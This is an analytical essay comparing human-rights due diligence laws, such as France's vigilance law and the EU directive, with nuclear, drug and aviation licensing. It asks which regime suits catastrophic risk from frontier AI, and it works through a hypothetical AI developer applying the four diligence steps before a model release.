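# Due diligence versus licensing in high-hazard industries, and which suits catastrophic AI risk

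## What separates due diligence from licensing

Human-rights due diligence (HRDD) is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its harm to people's rights. Ex ante licensing forbids an activity or product until a public authority permits it. Both are meant to keep companies from hurting people, but only licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts.

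A clothing company might buy shirts from a few hundred factories, some of which may use forced labour. Under the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the company should look for such abuse, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it. If a supplier refuses to change and the company has no way to pressure it, the company should consider ending the relationship. The company makes that decision itself. It can keep selling shirts in the meantime, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it has looked hard enough before the next shipment.

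In the United States, a combined licence covers both building and running a nuclear reactor. Once the reactor is built, the utility still may not operate it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the national regulator, finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence (eCFR, *Operation under a combined license*). The licences for the Vogtle plant in Georgia let the company receive and possess fuel before that finding but not use it (Federal Register, 2021). The NRC made the finding for Vogtle Unit 3 on 3 August 2022, the first time a reactor had reached this point under the combined-licence process (NRC, 2022).

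### Four questions behind "process versus outcome"

The contrast between due diligence and licensing involves four questions that have separate answers: whether the duty is one of means or of result, who judges compliance, whether that judgment comes before or after the activity starts, and whether the duty is voluntary or binding. The contrast is often summarized as "process versus outcome", meaning that due diligence governs how a company behaves and licensing governs what results, but this summary conflates the four questions.

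Lawyers distinguish an obligation of means from an obligation of result. An obligation of means is a duty to make appropriate efforts, so a surgeon who operates competently has met it even if the patient dies. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, so a haulier who promises to deliver a crate intact has breached it if the crate arrives damaged, however careful the haulier was. Human rights due diligence (HRDD) is an obligation of means. *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe* (Deva, 2023) points out that HRDD carries no responsibility to achieve a result, even where the company itself caused the harm. Deva warns against confusing this process with the wider responsibility in the Guiding Principles to avoid infringing people's rights, which sounds like an obligation of result. The process is the part that European legislators have turned into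 law. Deva would have the law hold companies to an obligation of result for their own conduct and an obligation of means for their business partners' conduct.

Under the Guiding Principles, the company judges its own conduct. Its reports should contain enough information for others to evaluate its response, so an investor or a campaign group can say that it has done too little, but their objections do not oblige it to stop. Under other arrangements, the judge is a court, a government inspector or a private certifier. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe the scheme in *Management-Based Regulation* and note that private certifiers in general have an incentive to satisfy the clients who pay them.

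Regulators can impose the same duty but review compliance at different times. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of fish processors, which had to write a plan identifying the hazards in their production and the limits for controlling them in both the United States and Canada. Canadian processors needed the regulator's approval in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluated plans later. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to the FDA's limited resources for the number of sites it oversaw. HRDD also has an early stage, because the Guiding Principles ask companies to assess the effects of a new activity before it begins, but the company makes that assessment itself.

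HRDD began as voluntary, but some countries have since made it binding. The Guiding Principles keep the corporate responsibility separate from legal liability, which they leave to national law. In 2017 France made diligence compulsory for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". Any interested party can ask a court to order compliance, and a company that neglects its duty can owe damages for harm it could have prevented. But claimants must prove both the company's fault and the causal link to their injury, and Deva classes the French duty as one of process, which requires effort but no particular result. By early 2023 the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and Germany had also passed diligence laws.

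The simplified table below compares HRDD with four regimes from high-hazard industries. One of them, the safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of offshore oil installations in British waters have to write one.

| Regime | Means or result? | Who judges? | Before or after? | Voluntary or binding? |
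|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRDD | Means | The company; also a court or agency where a statute provides for it | Outside judgment, if any, comes after | Voluntary under the UN principles; binding in France and some other countries |
| Nuclear licensing | Both: the plant must meet acceptance criteria, and the owner must run a quality assurance programme | The nuclear regulator | Before operation; inspections continue after | Binding |
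| Aircraft certification | Both: the design must meet safety standards, and the maker must show this by accepted methods | The aviation authority, which lets the maker's own staff make some findings (delegation) | Before the aircraft enters service; oversight continues after | Binding |
| Drug approval | Both: the evidence must show safety and efficacy, and trials must follow a protocol | The drug regulator | Before sale; the regulator can withdraw the drug after | Binding |
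| Safety case (British offshore oil) | Mainly means: the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable | The regulator, on the operator's argument | Before operation; inspections continue after | Binding |

### Licensing depends on process too

Reactor licensing also relies on checks of means, so the regimes do not divide as neatly as the "means or result" column suggests. The public wants decades without a serious accident, but no regulator can observe that before start-up, so the staff check what they can. According to the Federal Register (2022), the finding for Vogtle Unit 3 rested mainly on the staff's review of the company's notifications about its inspections, tests and analyses, together with the staff's inspection of that work. Process rules support those notifications. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*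 lists a compulsory quality assurance programme, which is a system of planned checks on activities that affect safety-related equipment. Even the test for letting a plant run while a hearing is pending, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", is a judgment about likelihood and does not guarantee a result.

Drug approval relies on process at least as heavily. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before going further, then uses the test data to decide whether it may proceed. For a drug, Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main cost to the firm comes from these experiments more than from the agency's decision. Because the regulator can veto a launch, and probably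 sets a higher bar for it than the firm would set for itself, the firm has a reason to test more than it otherwise would.

Licensing differs from HRDD mainly in requiring a company to satisfy an authority that can refuse before the activity proceeds. Under HRDD, the company only has to satisfy itself. The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete. The clothing company goes on selling while it investigates a doubtful supplier, and the supplier's workers bear the risk in the meantime. A reactor stays shut if a test result is missing, at the expense of the utility and its customers.

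Licensing depends on having enough qualified staff to review what they approve. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 audit of American meat inspection, in which the General Accounting Office found that the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but that they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The plants did not need prior approval, but if they had, they would have either waited a very long time or been approved without proper review.

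### Rules about planning and rules about results

Coglianese and Lazer offer a more exact vocabulary. They classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in:

- Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts. It prescribes equipment or steps.
- A performance standard applies to the output. It sets a level of safety that the firm must show and leaves the method to the firm, as when a rule caps workers' exposure to a chemical without saying how to stay under the cap.
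- Management-based regulation applies when the firm plans. It requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks without prescribing the measures or the outcome.

American chemical safety law is an example of management-based regulation. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required firms to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, and audit their compliance every three years. A statute that compels human rights due diligence (HRDD) is also a form of management-based regulation.

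Performance standards work when government can measure the output cheaply, and technology rules work when firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, as in chemical safety. The 1992 rule covered more than 25,000 very different facilities, accidents are rare, and no laboratory test can certify that a site handles its chemicals safely.

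The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* also distinguishes rules that target one component of a hazard from rules that target the whole problem. An order to set up a safety management programme targets the whole problem by prescribing a means, while an order to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards, an example from a presentation by Coglianese, does so by prescribing an end. People confuse these two kinds of order. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that management rules are sometimes called "performance-based", much as licensing is called "outcome-based".

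Coglianese and Lazer also model when the law needs to enforce planning. Left alone, a firm plans if it expects to gain more from carrying out the plan than the planning costs, and it follows the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. When both conditions hold, a voluntary scheme is enough. When planning looks too expensive but carrying out the plan would be profitable, the law need only require planning. Massachusetts relies on this theory for toxic chemicals. It requires firms to plan but not to follow their plans, yet about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. When neither condition holds, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the law has to enforce both the planning and the carrying out of the plan.

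Forcing firms to act on what their planning uncovers, without also requiring them to plan, can backfire. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million. The expected payoff, E(M), is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to carry out for $2 million. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before the cost of planning, so the firm would rather not plan. A law that punishes inaction on known hazards therefore also needs to require firms to search for hazards.

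### Why the comparison matters for AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or operators could lose the ability to shut a system down. The concern is mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

People disagree about which regime fits because frontier AI resembles both the reactor and the chemical plant in some ways. Its worst outcomes, like a reactor accident, would be impossible to put right afterwards. HRDD relies heavily on companies tracking the harm they cause, remedying it and adjusting, which is little use after a catastrophe. This favours requiring permission first, and Carpenter and Ezell list several proposals for an FDA-style licence, but they doubt that the drug model would transfer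 easily. A drug regulator assesses a definite product and usually knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage. With frontier AI, the product is hard to define, and nobody can attach reliable probabilities to many of the harms.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) prefer management-based regulation. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' summary, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules and that a flexible "leash" would work better than a prescriptive guardrail.

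That argument concerns what the rule should require of a developer, but not whether the developer must wait for government approval, as the Canadian fish processors had to. Coglianese and Lazer's criteria favour early government involvement where an acceptable plan is hard to specify in advance and where firms have reason to hide what they find. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. The criteria count against prior approval where there are many sites and few inspectors. Only a small number of companies build frontier models, so the workload would be far smaller than for 25,000 chemical facilities. Finding inspectors who can tell a sound safety plan from a poor one would be harder, and the Department of Agriculture struggled to do that for meat.

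## How human-rights due diligence works and what it has achieved

Under Principle 15 of the Guiding Principles, a company should publicly commit to respecting human rights, run a due diligence process, and have a way to repair harm it causes or contributes to. Its most senior managers should approve the commitment. The due diligence process has four steps: assess, act, track and communicate.

### The four steps

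To assess its risks under HRDD, a company works out whom it might hurt and how, whereas ordinary corporate risk management covers threats to the company itself, such as lawsuits or lost sales. If a new mine will dry up a village's wells, that is a human-rights risk even if the villagers could never afford to sue. According to the United Nations commentary, the company should repeat the assessment before major decisions, such as launching a product, and periodically after that. It should consult the people who might suffer or, where it cannot, independent experts, including human rights campaigners.

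Next, the company acts on its findings by giving someone the responsibility and budget to deal with them. What it should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company causes harm through its own conduct and contributes to harm when it helps or pushes someone else to cause it. In both cases, it should stop its part and help repair the damage. Harm is directly linked to a company when a business partner causes it in connection with the company's products or services, without the company contributing. The company should then use its influence over the partner but need not provide the remedy itself.

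This influence is called leverage. A company with little leverage may be able to gain more, for instance by training the supplier's managers or working with other buyers. If the supplier provides something essential that the company cannot get elsewhere, the company may take longer to decide whether to leave, but it should expect to see change sooner when the abuse is worse.

Large companies cannot address every human-rights harm at once. Nestlé, as Deva points out, has 165,000 suppliers and 695,000 farmers in its supply chains. Under Principle 24, a company that has to choose should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreparable if it delayed. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (how far anyone could restore the victims to their earlier situation), but not on likelihood. A factory that underpays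 its workers and locks its fire exits should therefore deal with the exits first, even if a fire is unlikely, because it can make up the wages later but cannot bring back people who die in a fire.

Tracking means checking whether the response worked, using numbers where possible and feedback from outside the company, such as workers' complaints. The last step is to tell people. A company whose operations carry a risk of severe harm should publish formal reports, though it can leave out details that would endanger someone or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

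### A risk process or a standard of conduct?

A chemical company might follow all four steps conscientiously and still have a leak that poisons its neighbours' drinking water. Lawyers disagree about how the Guiding Principles apply when a careful company is involved in harm. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*, trace this disagreement to two meanings of "due diligence".

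Business people normally use "due diligence" to mean an investigation that protects the investigator. Before buying a firm, for example, the buyer checks its contracts, debts and any polluted land. Human rights lawyers use the term to mean a standard of conduct. This standard goes back to Roman law, under which a person who accidentally harmed someone was liable if a prudent head of household would have avoided the harm. In international law, a state must take reasonable care to stop private people on its territory from violating others' rights, but it cannot plead reasonable care as a defence when its own agents commit the violation.

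Some laws deliberately combine the two meanings. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, the directors of a company that sells shares are liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they show both that they investigated reasonably and that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the Guiding Principles also use both meanings but do not explain how they fit together.

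They see two practical consequences. First, companies may think that running the process fulfils their whole responsibility. A 2012 guide from an oil and gas industry association described HRDD as good industry practice for managing potential issues. It barely covered the underlying responsibility to respect human rights, and did not cover remedy at all. Second, it is unclear whether the company with the leaking chemical plant owes its neighbours anything. If due diligence is the standard of conduct, a company that exercised it has met its responsibility and owes them nothing. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale reject that reading. They would hold a company strictly responsible for harm it causes itself, however careful it was, and apply the due diligence standard only to harm by third parties.

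Ruggie led the work on the Guiding Principles as the UN's special representative, with Sherman as a senior legal adviser. Their reply, also titled *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles* (2017), denies that there is any confusion. They argue that the corporate responsibility rests on a social norm, so Roman law and the duties of states have no bearing on it. A company needs the acceptance of the people around it as well as a legal right to operate, and this acceptance depends on not infringing their rights. Whether a company must provide a remedy depends on how it was involved. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should help repair it, even if it had excellent policies and could not have foreseen what happened.

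Ruggie and Sherman also object that Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's rule would release a careful company from repairing harm it did not foresee. This is true only of harm caused by third parties. Under that rule, companies are strictly responsible for harm they cause themselves, so both sides would require the chemical company to help its neighbours.

Ruggie and Sherman disagree with Bonnitcha and McCorquodale about a company's responsibility for harm done by its business partners. Suppose a retailer shortens its delivery deadlines so much that a supplier forces its staff to work through the night. For Ruggie and Sherman, the retailer has contributed to the abuse and owes part of the remedy, however diligent it was. A rule that distinguishes only between harm a company causes itself and harm third parties cause could excuse the retailer if it had been diligent. If the retailer did nothing to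 encourage the abuse, Ruggie and Sherman would not require it to provide a remedy, but Bonnitcha and McCorquodale would still hold it responsible if it had been careless.

A social norm can require more than the law does, but no court enforces it. Pressure to comply comes from customers, investors and campaigners, and Deva finds that pressure patchy and unpredictable. A company that sells raw materials to other companies may never face it.

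### From principle to statute

France's 2017 law made the norm subject to court review. A French vigilance plan must contain a map of the company's risks, procedures for checking subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent serious harm, an alert system for complaints and a way of monitoring results. These elements roughly match the four steps of HRDD.

Judges have been slow to rule on companies' plans under France's duty of vigilance law. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) counts 13 lawsuits and 10 further formal notices, which claimants must send before suing. The first ruling on the content of a plan came in December 2023, when a Paris court agreed with a trade union that the postal and banking group La Poste had not mapped the risks to its workers in enough detail. An appeal court confirmed the ruling in June 2025.

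A court first awarded damages in March 2026, against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. Workers at a subsidiary's factory in Turkey had handled harmful products without suitable equipment, and managers had forced them to work overtime and pressed them not to join a union. Although the law imposes only an obligation of means, the court found that defects in the parent company's plan had helped cause the harm, and it awarded compensation to several employees and a trade union.

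French courts have been less willing to hear claims about risks that affect everyone. Several associations and 16 local authorities sued TotalEnergies over its greenhouse gas emissions. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal held that a local authority could sue only if it showed a specific effect of global warming on its own territory, which only the City of Paris had done.

Germany relies more on officials for enforcement. As Deva described the German law in 2023, a federal agency could fine companies that neglected their diligence, and fined companies could lose access to public contracts for up to three years. The law created no civil liability, though trade unions and campaign groups could sue on behalf of victims who had a claim under other laws. It was due to cover about 900 companies in 2023 and about 4,800 from 2024.

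The European Union then wrote a common rule for its members, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) on corporate sustainability due diligence. Recital 19 classes the directive's main duties as obligations of means, which do not require companies to guarantee a result. It gives the example of a supplier whose abuses result from state intervention, which a foreign customer may be unable to change. Companies must take "appropriate measures", meaning measures that can deal effectively with the harm, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company.

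In February 2026, Directive (EU) 2026/470 cut back the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), before any company had to comply with the original rules. The amended directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU, however many people they employ. Separate rules apply to corporate groups and franchises. National governments have to apply the main duties from 26 July 2029.

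Each government must appoint an authority that can investigate companies, order them to end a breach and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The amendment also removed the EU-wide rule that made companies liable to victims. Victims now have to rely on national law, and they have a right to full compensation where it makes the company liable. In France, claimants therefore keep the route that the Yves Rocher workers used.

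The directive requires no prior approval. If a supplier's abuses persist after everything else has failed, the company must stop expanding the relationship and, where the law governing it allows, suspend the activities concerned. But it does not have to suspend them if that would cause clearly worse harm. It can also keep working with the supplier, without risking a penalty for that alone, as long as it can reasonably expect a stronger improvement plan to succeed. The company makes these judgments first, and the authority may review them later.

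### What researchers have measured

Harm to people in distant supply chains is hard to count, so researchers have mostly measured what companies publish, how much they earn and how rating agencies score them.

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2020) scored 229 large companies in farming, clothing, electronics, car-making, and mining and energy, based mainly on what they had made public. On human-rights due diligence, 46.2% of them scored zero, as did about two-thirds of the 30 carmakers. Pressure from investors had achieved little by then. In March 2020, 176 investors together managing more than $4.5 trillion wrote to the 95 companies that had scored zero the year before, and 79 of those companies scored zero again. The companies had only a few months to respond, in the first year of the pandemic, but the Guiding Principles were already nine years old.

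A zero means that the researchers could not find enough public information to award even half a mark. Some companies may do more than they publish, but publishing is one of the four steps, and outsiders cannot tell a company that does the work without reporting it from one that does nothing.

The benchmark also recorded 225 allegations of severe abuse from 2017 to 2019, involving 104 of the companies. The most common allegations concerned forced labour, child labour and dangerous workplaces. The companies provided a remedy that satisfied the victims in only 4% of cases, or about nine. Some of the accused companies had scored well on their commitments and their HRDD. Allegations are not proof, and well-known companies probably attract more of them, so these figures cannot show whether HRDD reduces abuse.

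Compulsory diligence makes a better test, because researchers can compare companies that a law covers with companies that it does not. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, did this for 11,504 French firms using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the two groups changed after the law took effect. They found no significant effect on whether the regulated firms made a profit, although critics had predicted that compliance costs and disrupted supply chains would reduce profits. The likelihood of making a profit did fall slightly in the years before the law.

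This is a good answer to the complaint that due diligence laws ruin companies, but it doesn't show whether the laws reduce harm. A law could cost firms almost nothing because it protects workers cheaply or because it changes very little.

Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues looked for changes in conduct in the ESG ratings of 141 listed French companies between 2010 and 2023. These ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors. Overall scores came out 12–16% lower for companies under the vigilance law, although the researchers had expected those companies to improve relative to the others. The social scores fell, as did the environmental scores from one of the two rating agencies, but the governance scores, which measure matters outside the law, showed no significant change. The second agency's ratings showed a broadly similar pattern.

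Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues do not conclude that the law made companies behave worse. One of their explanations is that companies had previously tailored their policies to the rating formulas, and the threat of lawsuits shifted their effort to legal risks. Another is that the vigilance plans exposed existing problems. They cannot tell from their data which of these is right. The companies under the law were also trending differently from the others before it passed, which weakens the comparison even after a statistical correction. Only 59 of the 141 companies had ratings for the whole period.

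*Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* [global value chains] (2026) studied the same law, also with a difference-in-differences design and data from the same main rating agency, but reached the opposite result. It found that human rights scores rose significantly after the law, especially among companies that had started low. However, it attributes the rise more to better procedures and disclosure than to less harm.

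The ratings are a poor basis for deciding whether HRDD protects anyone, because one careful study found that the law raised them, another found that it lowered them, and both sets of researchers doubt that they track harm. Deva cites a 2021 review by McCorquodale and Nolan that reached a similar conclusion, finding that HRDD's power to prevent abuse was still only a possibility, and the later French studies do not overturn it.

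### Cosmetic compliance and missing red lines

In 2019, the legal scholar Ingrid Landau offered one explanation for these results. A company can practise "cosmetic compliance", producing the policies, risk maps and reports that due diligence calls for without changing what it does. Landau, whom Deva quotes, warned that regulating process tends to draw attention away from outcomes. The company also decides how much to consult, when and with whom.

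Deva gives the example of a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha. Thousands of farmers opposed giving up their land for it. The company, JSW, held a public consultation, offered jobs and other ways of earning a living, and continued the project. The farmers could speak at the consultation but had no right to refuse. In Deva's view, the consultation served to get the plant built, and the farmers' fundamental objection never had a chance of stopping it.

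Besides the lack of a duty of result, Deva criticises the absence of red lines, meaning activities a company should not undertake however diligent it is. Deva argues that a tobacco company could never respect all human rights, because its product harms people when used as intended. Location can also be an obstacle, since a company with suppliers in Xinjiang may be unable to investigate forced labour there independently and so would learn little from carrying out the four steps. Deva graded the French, Dutch, Swiss, Norwegian and German laws from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria. All five scored 0 for requiring outcomes, and only the German law came close to setting a red line, because it contemplates ending a business relationship in some situations.

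One argument against a duty of result, given in the EU's recital, is that a company cannot guarantee what a foreign government or a distant supplier will do. That is a sound reason not to impose such a duty for other people's conduct, but it does not answer Deva, who proposes one only for the company's own conduct. Ruggie and Sherman have a better reply, which is that under the Guiding Principles companies are already expected to repair harm they caused, whether or not they were careful. But that expectation is social, and the benchmark's 4% suggests that companies rarely meet it.

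Fixed requirements can also backfire. India's company law requires large firms to spend at least 2% of their profits on social projects or explain why they have not. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues cite research showing that firms that had been spending less than this raised their spending, while those that had been spending more cut theirs towards the minimum. They argue that the French law avoids this problem because it sets no number that a company could treat as enough. The drawback is that a company cannot know in advance whether its plan will satisfy a judge.

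French court rulings are the best answer to the concern about cosmetic compliance. In the La Poste case, judges found the company's plan too vague. In the Yves Rocher case, a poor plan led to damages. A company that expects such scrutiny has a reason to do more than fill in forms. But there have been only 13 lawsuits in nine years, so most companies can expect to avoid it.

The objection that diligence laws set no red lines has no comparable answer. The EU directive can require a company to suspend dealings with a particular partner, but it does not ban any product or line of business. Deva therefore sees diligence laws as a step in the right direction and wants governments to add other tools, including bans and strict liability.

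### An AI developer follows the four steps

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that may help someone build a biological weapon. To follow the Guiding Principles, the developer begins its assessment before the launch. Almost anyone could be at risk, and the rights at stake include life and health. Since the developer cannot consult the whole world, it brings in specialists in biology and biosecurity. They test whether the model gives untrained people dangerous help they could not easily find elsewhere, and whether users can get around its refusals.

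A successful attack could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo it, so it scores as high as possible on the severity test's criteria of scale, scope and irremediability. The developer therefore has to deal with this risk before more common but less serious ones, such as the model giving bad advice about a job application, even if customers complain about those more often.

The developer also has to ask how it would be involved in a harm. If a customer used its model to make a weapon, the developer might have contributed to the harm, or the harm might only be directly linked to its product. The developer would have trouble claiming only a direct link if it had released the model knowing that its safeguards were weak.

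Next, the developer acts, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, checking who its customers are, or delaying the release. The form of the release affects how much leverage the developer keeps. It can cut off a suspicious customer while the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it permanently loses that leverage once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

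Tracking is harder. The developer can count how often testers defeat the safeguards and how many accounts it closes, but the event it fears most should never happen even once. One of its analysts might put the chance of the model enabling an attack that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000 per year, and another might put it at 1 in a million. These numbers are invented, but a gap that wide is plausible for a risk with so little history. The first estimate implies an average of 100 deaths a year, and the second implies one. The chance of ten years without an attack is about 99.9% under the first estimate and about 99.999% under the second, so a decade without one would barely help the developer tell which to believe.

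Finally, the developer publishes a report. Because the risk is severe, the report should be formal and detailed enough for others to judge the developer's response. But the developer has good reason to leave out the most dangerous test results, which might help an attacker, and may also withhold commercial secrets. Outsiders would then lack some of the evidence they most need.

After following all four steps, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and none of the steps sets a tolerable probability. Severity puts the risk at the top of the list but doesn't show whether it is small enough to accept. The EU directive also uses likelihood to rank risks and choose proportionate measures, but it sets no level at which a company must stop. Under Principle 19, a company that may contribute to harm should take the "necessary steps" to prevent its contribution. Taken literally,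 this would rule out any product that carried some risk of contributing to harm, but in practice the developer decides which steps are necessary. Two developers with identical test results could therefore make opposite decisions about release, and both could plausibly claim to have followed the process.

No one else can block the release either. The biosecurity specialists can advise against it, but the developer can overrule them, much as JSW went ahead despite the farmers' opposition. The developer's own safety staff have only as much authority as its managers give them.

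Making due diligence compulsory would help somewhat. A French court can order a company to fix an inadequate plan, but claimants would first have to show they had a right to sue, and the TotalEnergies ruling suggests this could be difficult when the threat is to the whole population. The EU directive's thresholds depend on a company's size, not the danger of its products, so a European developer with 2,000 employees would generally fall outside it unless it belonged to a larger group. The directive might also not cover a customer's misuse of the model, because the only downstream activities it covers are distribution, transport and storage by business partners. It would more easily cover the developer's own testing and design choices.

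If the directive did apply, the supervisory authority could take interim measures against an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a veto. But the authority would have to learn of the danger in time and recognise it as imminent, and the developer could lawfully release the model while officials were still requesting the test results. If the authority acted too late, it could fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover, and victims could sue where national law allowed, though their claims would probably far exceed what the company could pay.

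## How nuclear reactors are licensed

In the United States, a company must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before building a nuclear reactor and again before operating it.

### From application to operation

The NRC's older licensing route has two approval gates, points that a company may not pass without the regulator's consent. According to the NRC, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and a separate operating licence to run it. The combined licence that Vogtle's owners used has been available as an alternative since 1989.

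To get a construction permit, the company files a preliminary safety analysis report. The report describes the site and the planned design, analyzes hypothetical accidents such as a burst cooling pipe, and explains which features would prevent or contain them. NRC specialists read the chapters in their fields and send the company written questions, and the answers sometimes lead to a redesign. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of questions at 4,000 for NuScale, a small-reactor developer that sought NRC certification of its design for use in later applications.

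The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviews the plant's safety case. Congress created this panel of experts to advise the NRC independently of its staff. Neighbours and campaign groups can challenge the application at a hearing before the agency's judges.

During construction, the company files a final safety analysis report with the finished design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee also review this report. If the NRC is satisfied, it issues the operating licence, which includes detailed limits on how the plant may run. For example, a plant might have to shut down if it can't repair a broken emergency generator within 72 hours.

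The NRC also stations full-time inspectors at every plant. They can go where they like without notice, and they move to another site after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. If anyone finds a serious danger, the NRC can order the plant to shut down at once and hear the owner's objections afterwards.

The agency does not always use that power in time. In 2001, after similar reactors had developed cracks, NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner asked for more time, based partly on a risk calculation, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water. The NRC's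 inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner expense had influenced the agency's decision.

### What "adequate protection" means

The legal test for a licence is whether the NRC has reasonable assurance that the plant will give the public "adequate protection", a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress did not define the phrase and left the regulator to give it a practical meaning, according to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

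In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations. Some of these set numerical limits. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives an example from Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The applicant has to show that, in the accidents a design must withstand, a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours. An average American receives that much in about 40 years.

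The presumption leaves the NRC a lot of discretion, because the agency can grant exemptions and tolerate some breaches while the owner fixes them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained in *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire protection rules that the NRC adopted in 1981. However, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may when asking for safety beyond that level.

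None of this sets a limit on how likely a meltdown can be. Early regulators could not calculate the odds, so they assumed the worst about a set of imagined accidents and required several layers of defence against them. Pressure for a numerical limit grew after March 1979, when about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be, and in 1986 the agency adopted its safety goals.

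The goals limit the added risk to people living near a plant. According to an NRC staff paper, accidents at the plant should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and its operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer from other causes. At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first limit is 0.001 × 0.0005, or 5 deaths per 10 million neighbours per year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 each year, so the second limit is 2 deaths per million neighbours per year.

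Engineers find those risks hard to calculate, because they depend on the weather, on where people live and on how fast they can leave. The NRC therefore uses two simpler working targets:

- Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of running a reactor.
- A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

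If each of the 94 operating reactors in the United States only just met the first target, a core damage accident would occur about once a century on average.

Neither the goals nor the targets are the legal condition for a licence. The NRC staff paper states that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation". The agency uses the numbers to help decide whether to make existing plants add equipment and whether to accept changes that owners propose. A reactor does not automatically lose its licence if its estimated core damage frequency is twice the target, and one with a frequency well below the target can still be refused a licence if it breaks the rules on fire protection or radiation doses.

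Part 53 gives risk estimates a larger role in licensing. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants must propose their own risk measures and objectives for them, then show how the design protects the public. But the NRC says these objectives are not a real-time requirement, so a plant would not break the law just because its estimated risk exceeded an objective.

Keeping the numbers out of the legal test makes sense because the estimates are uncertain, and a company that would lose its licence above a certain figure has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that keep its estimate below that figure. The advisory committee acknowledged in 1979 that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and it wanted numerical goals as a yardstick for that judgment.

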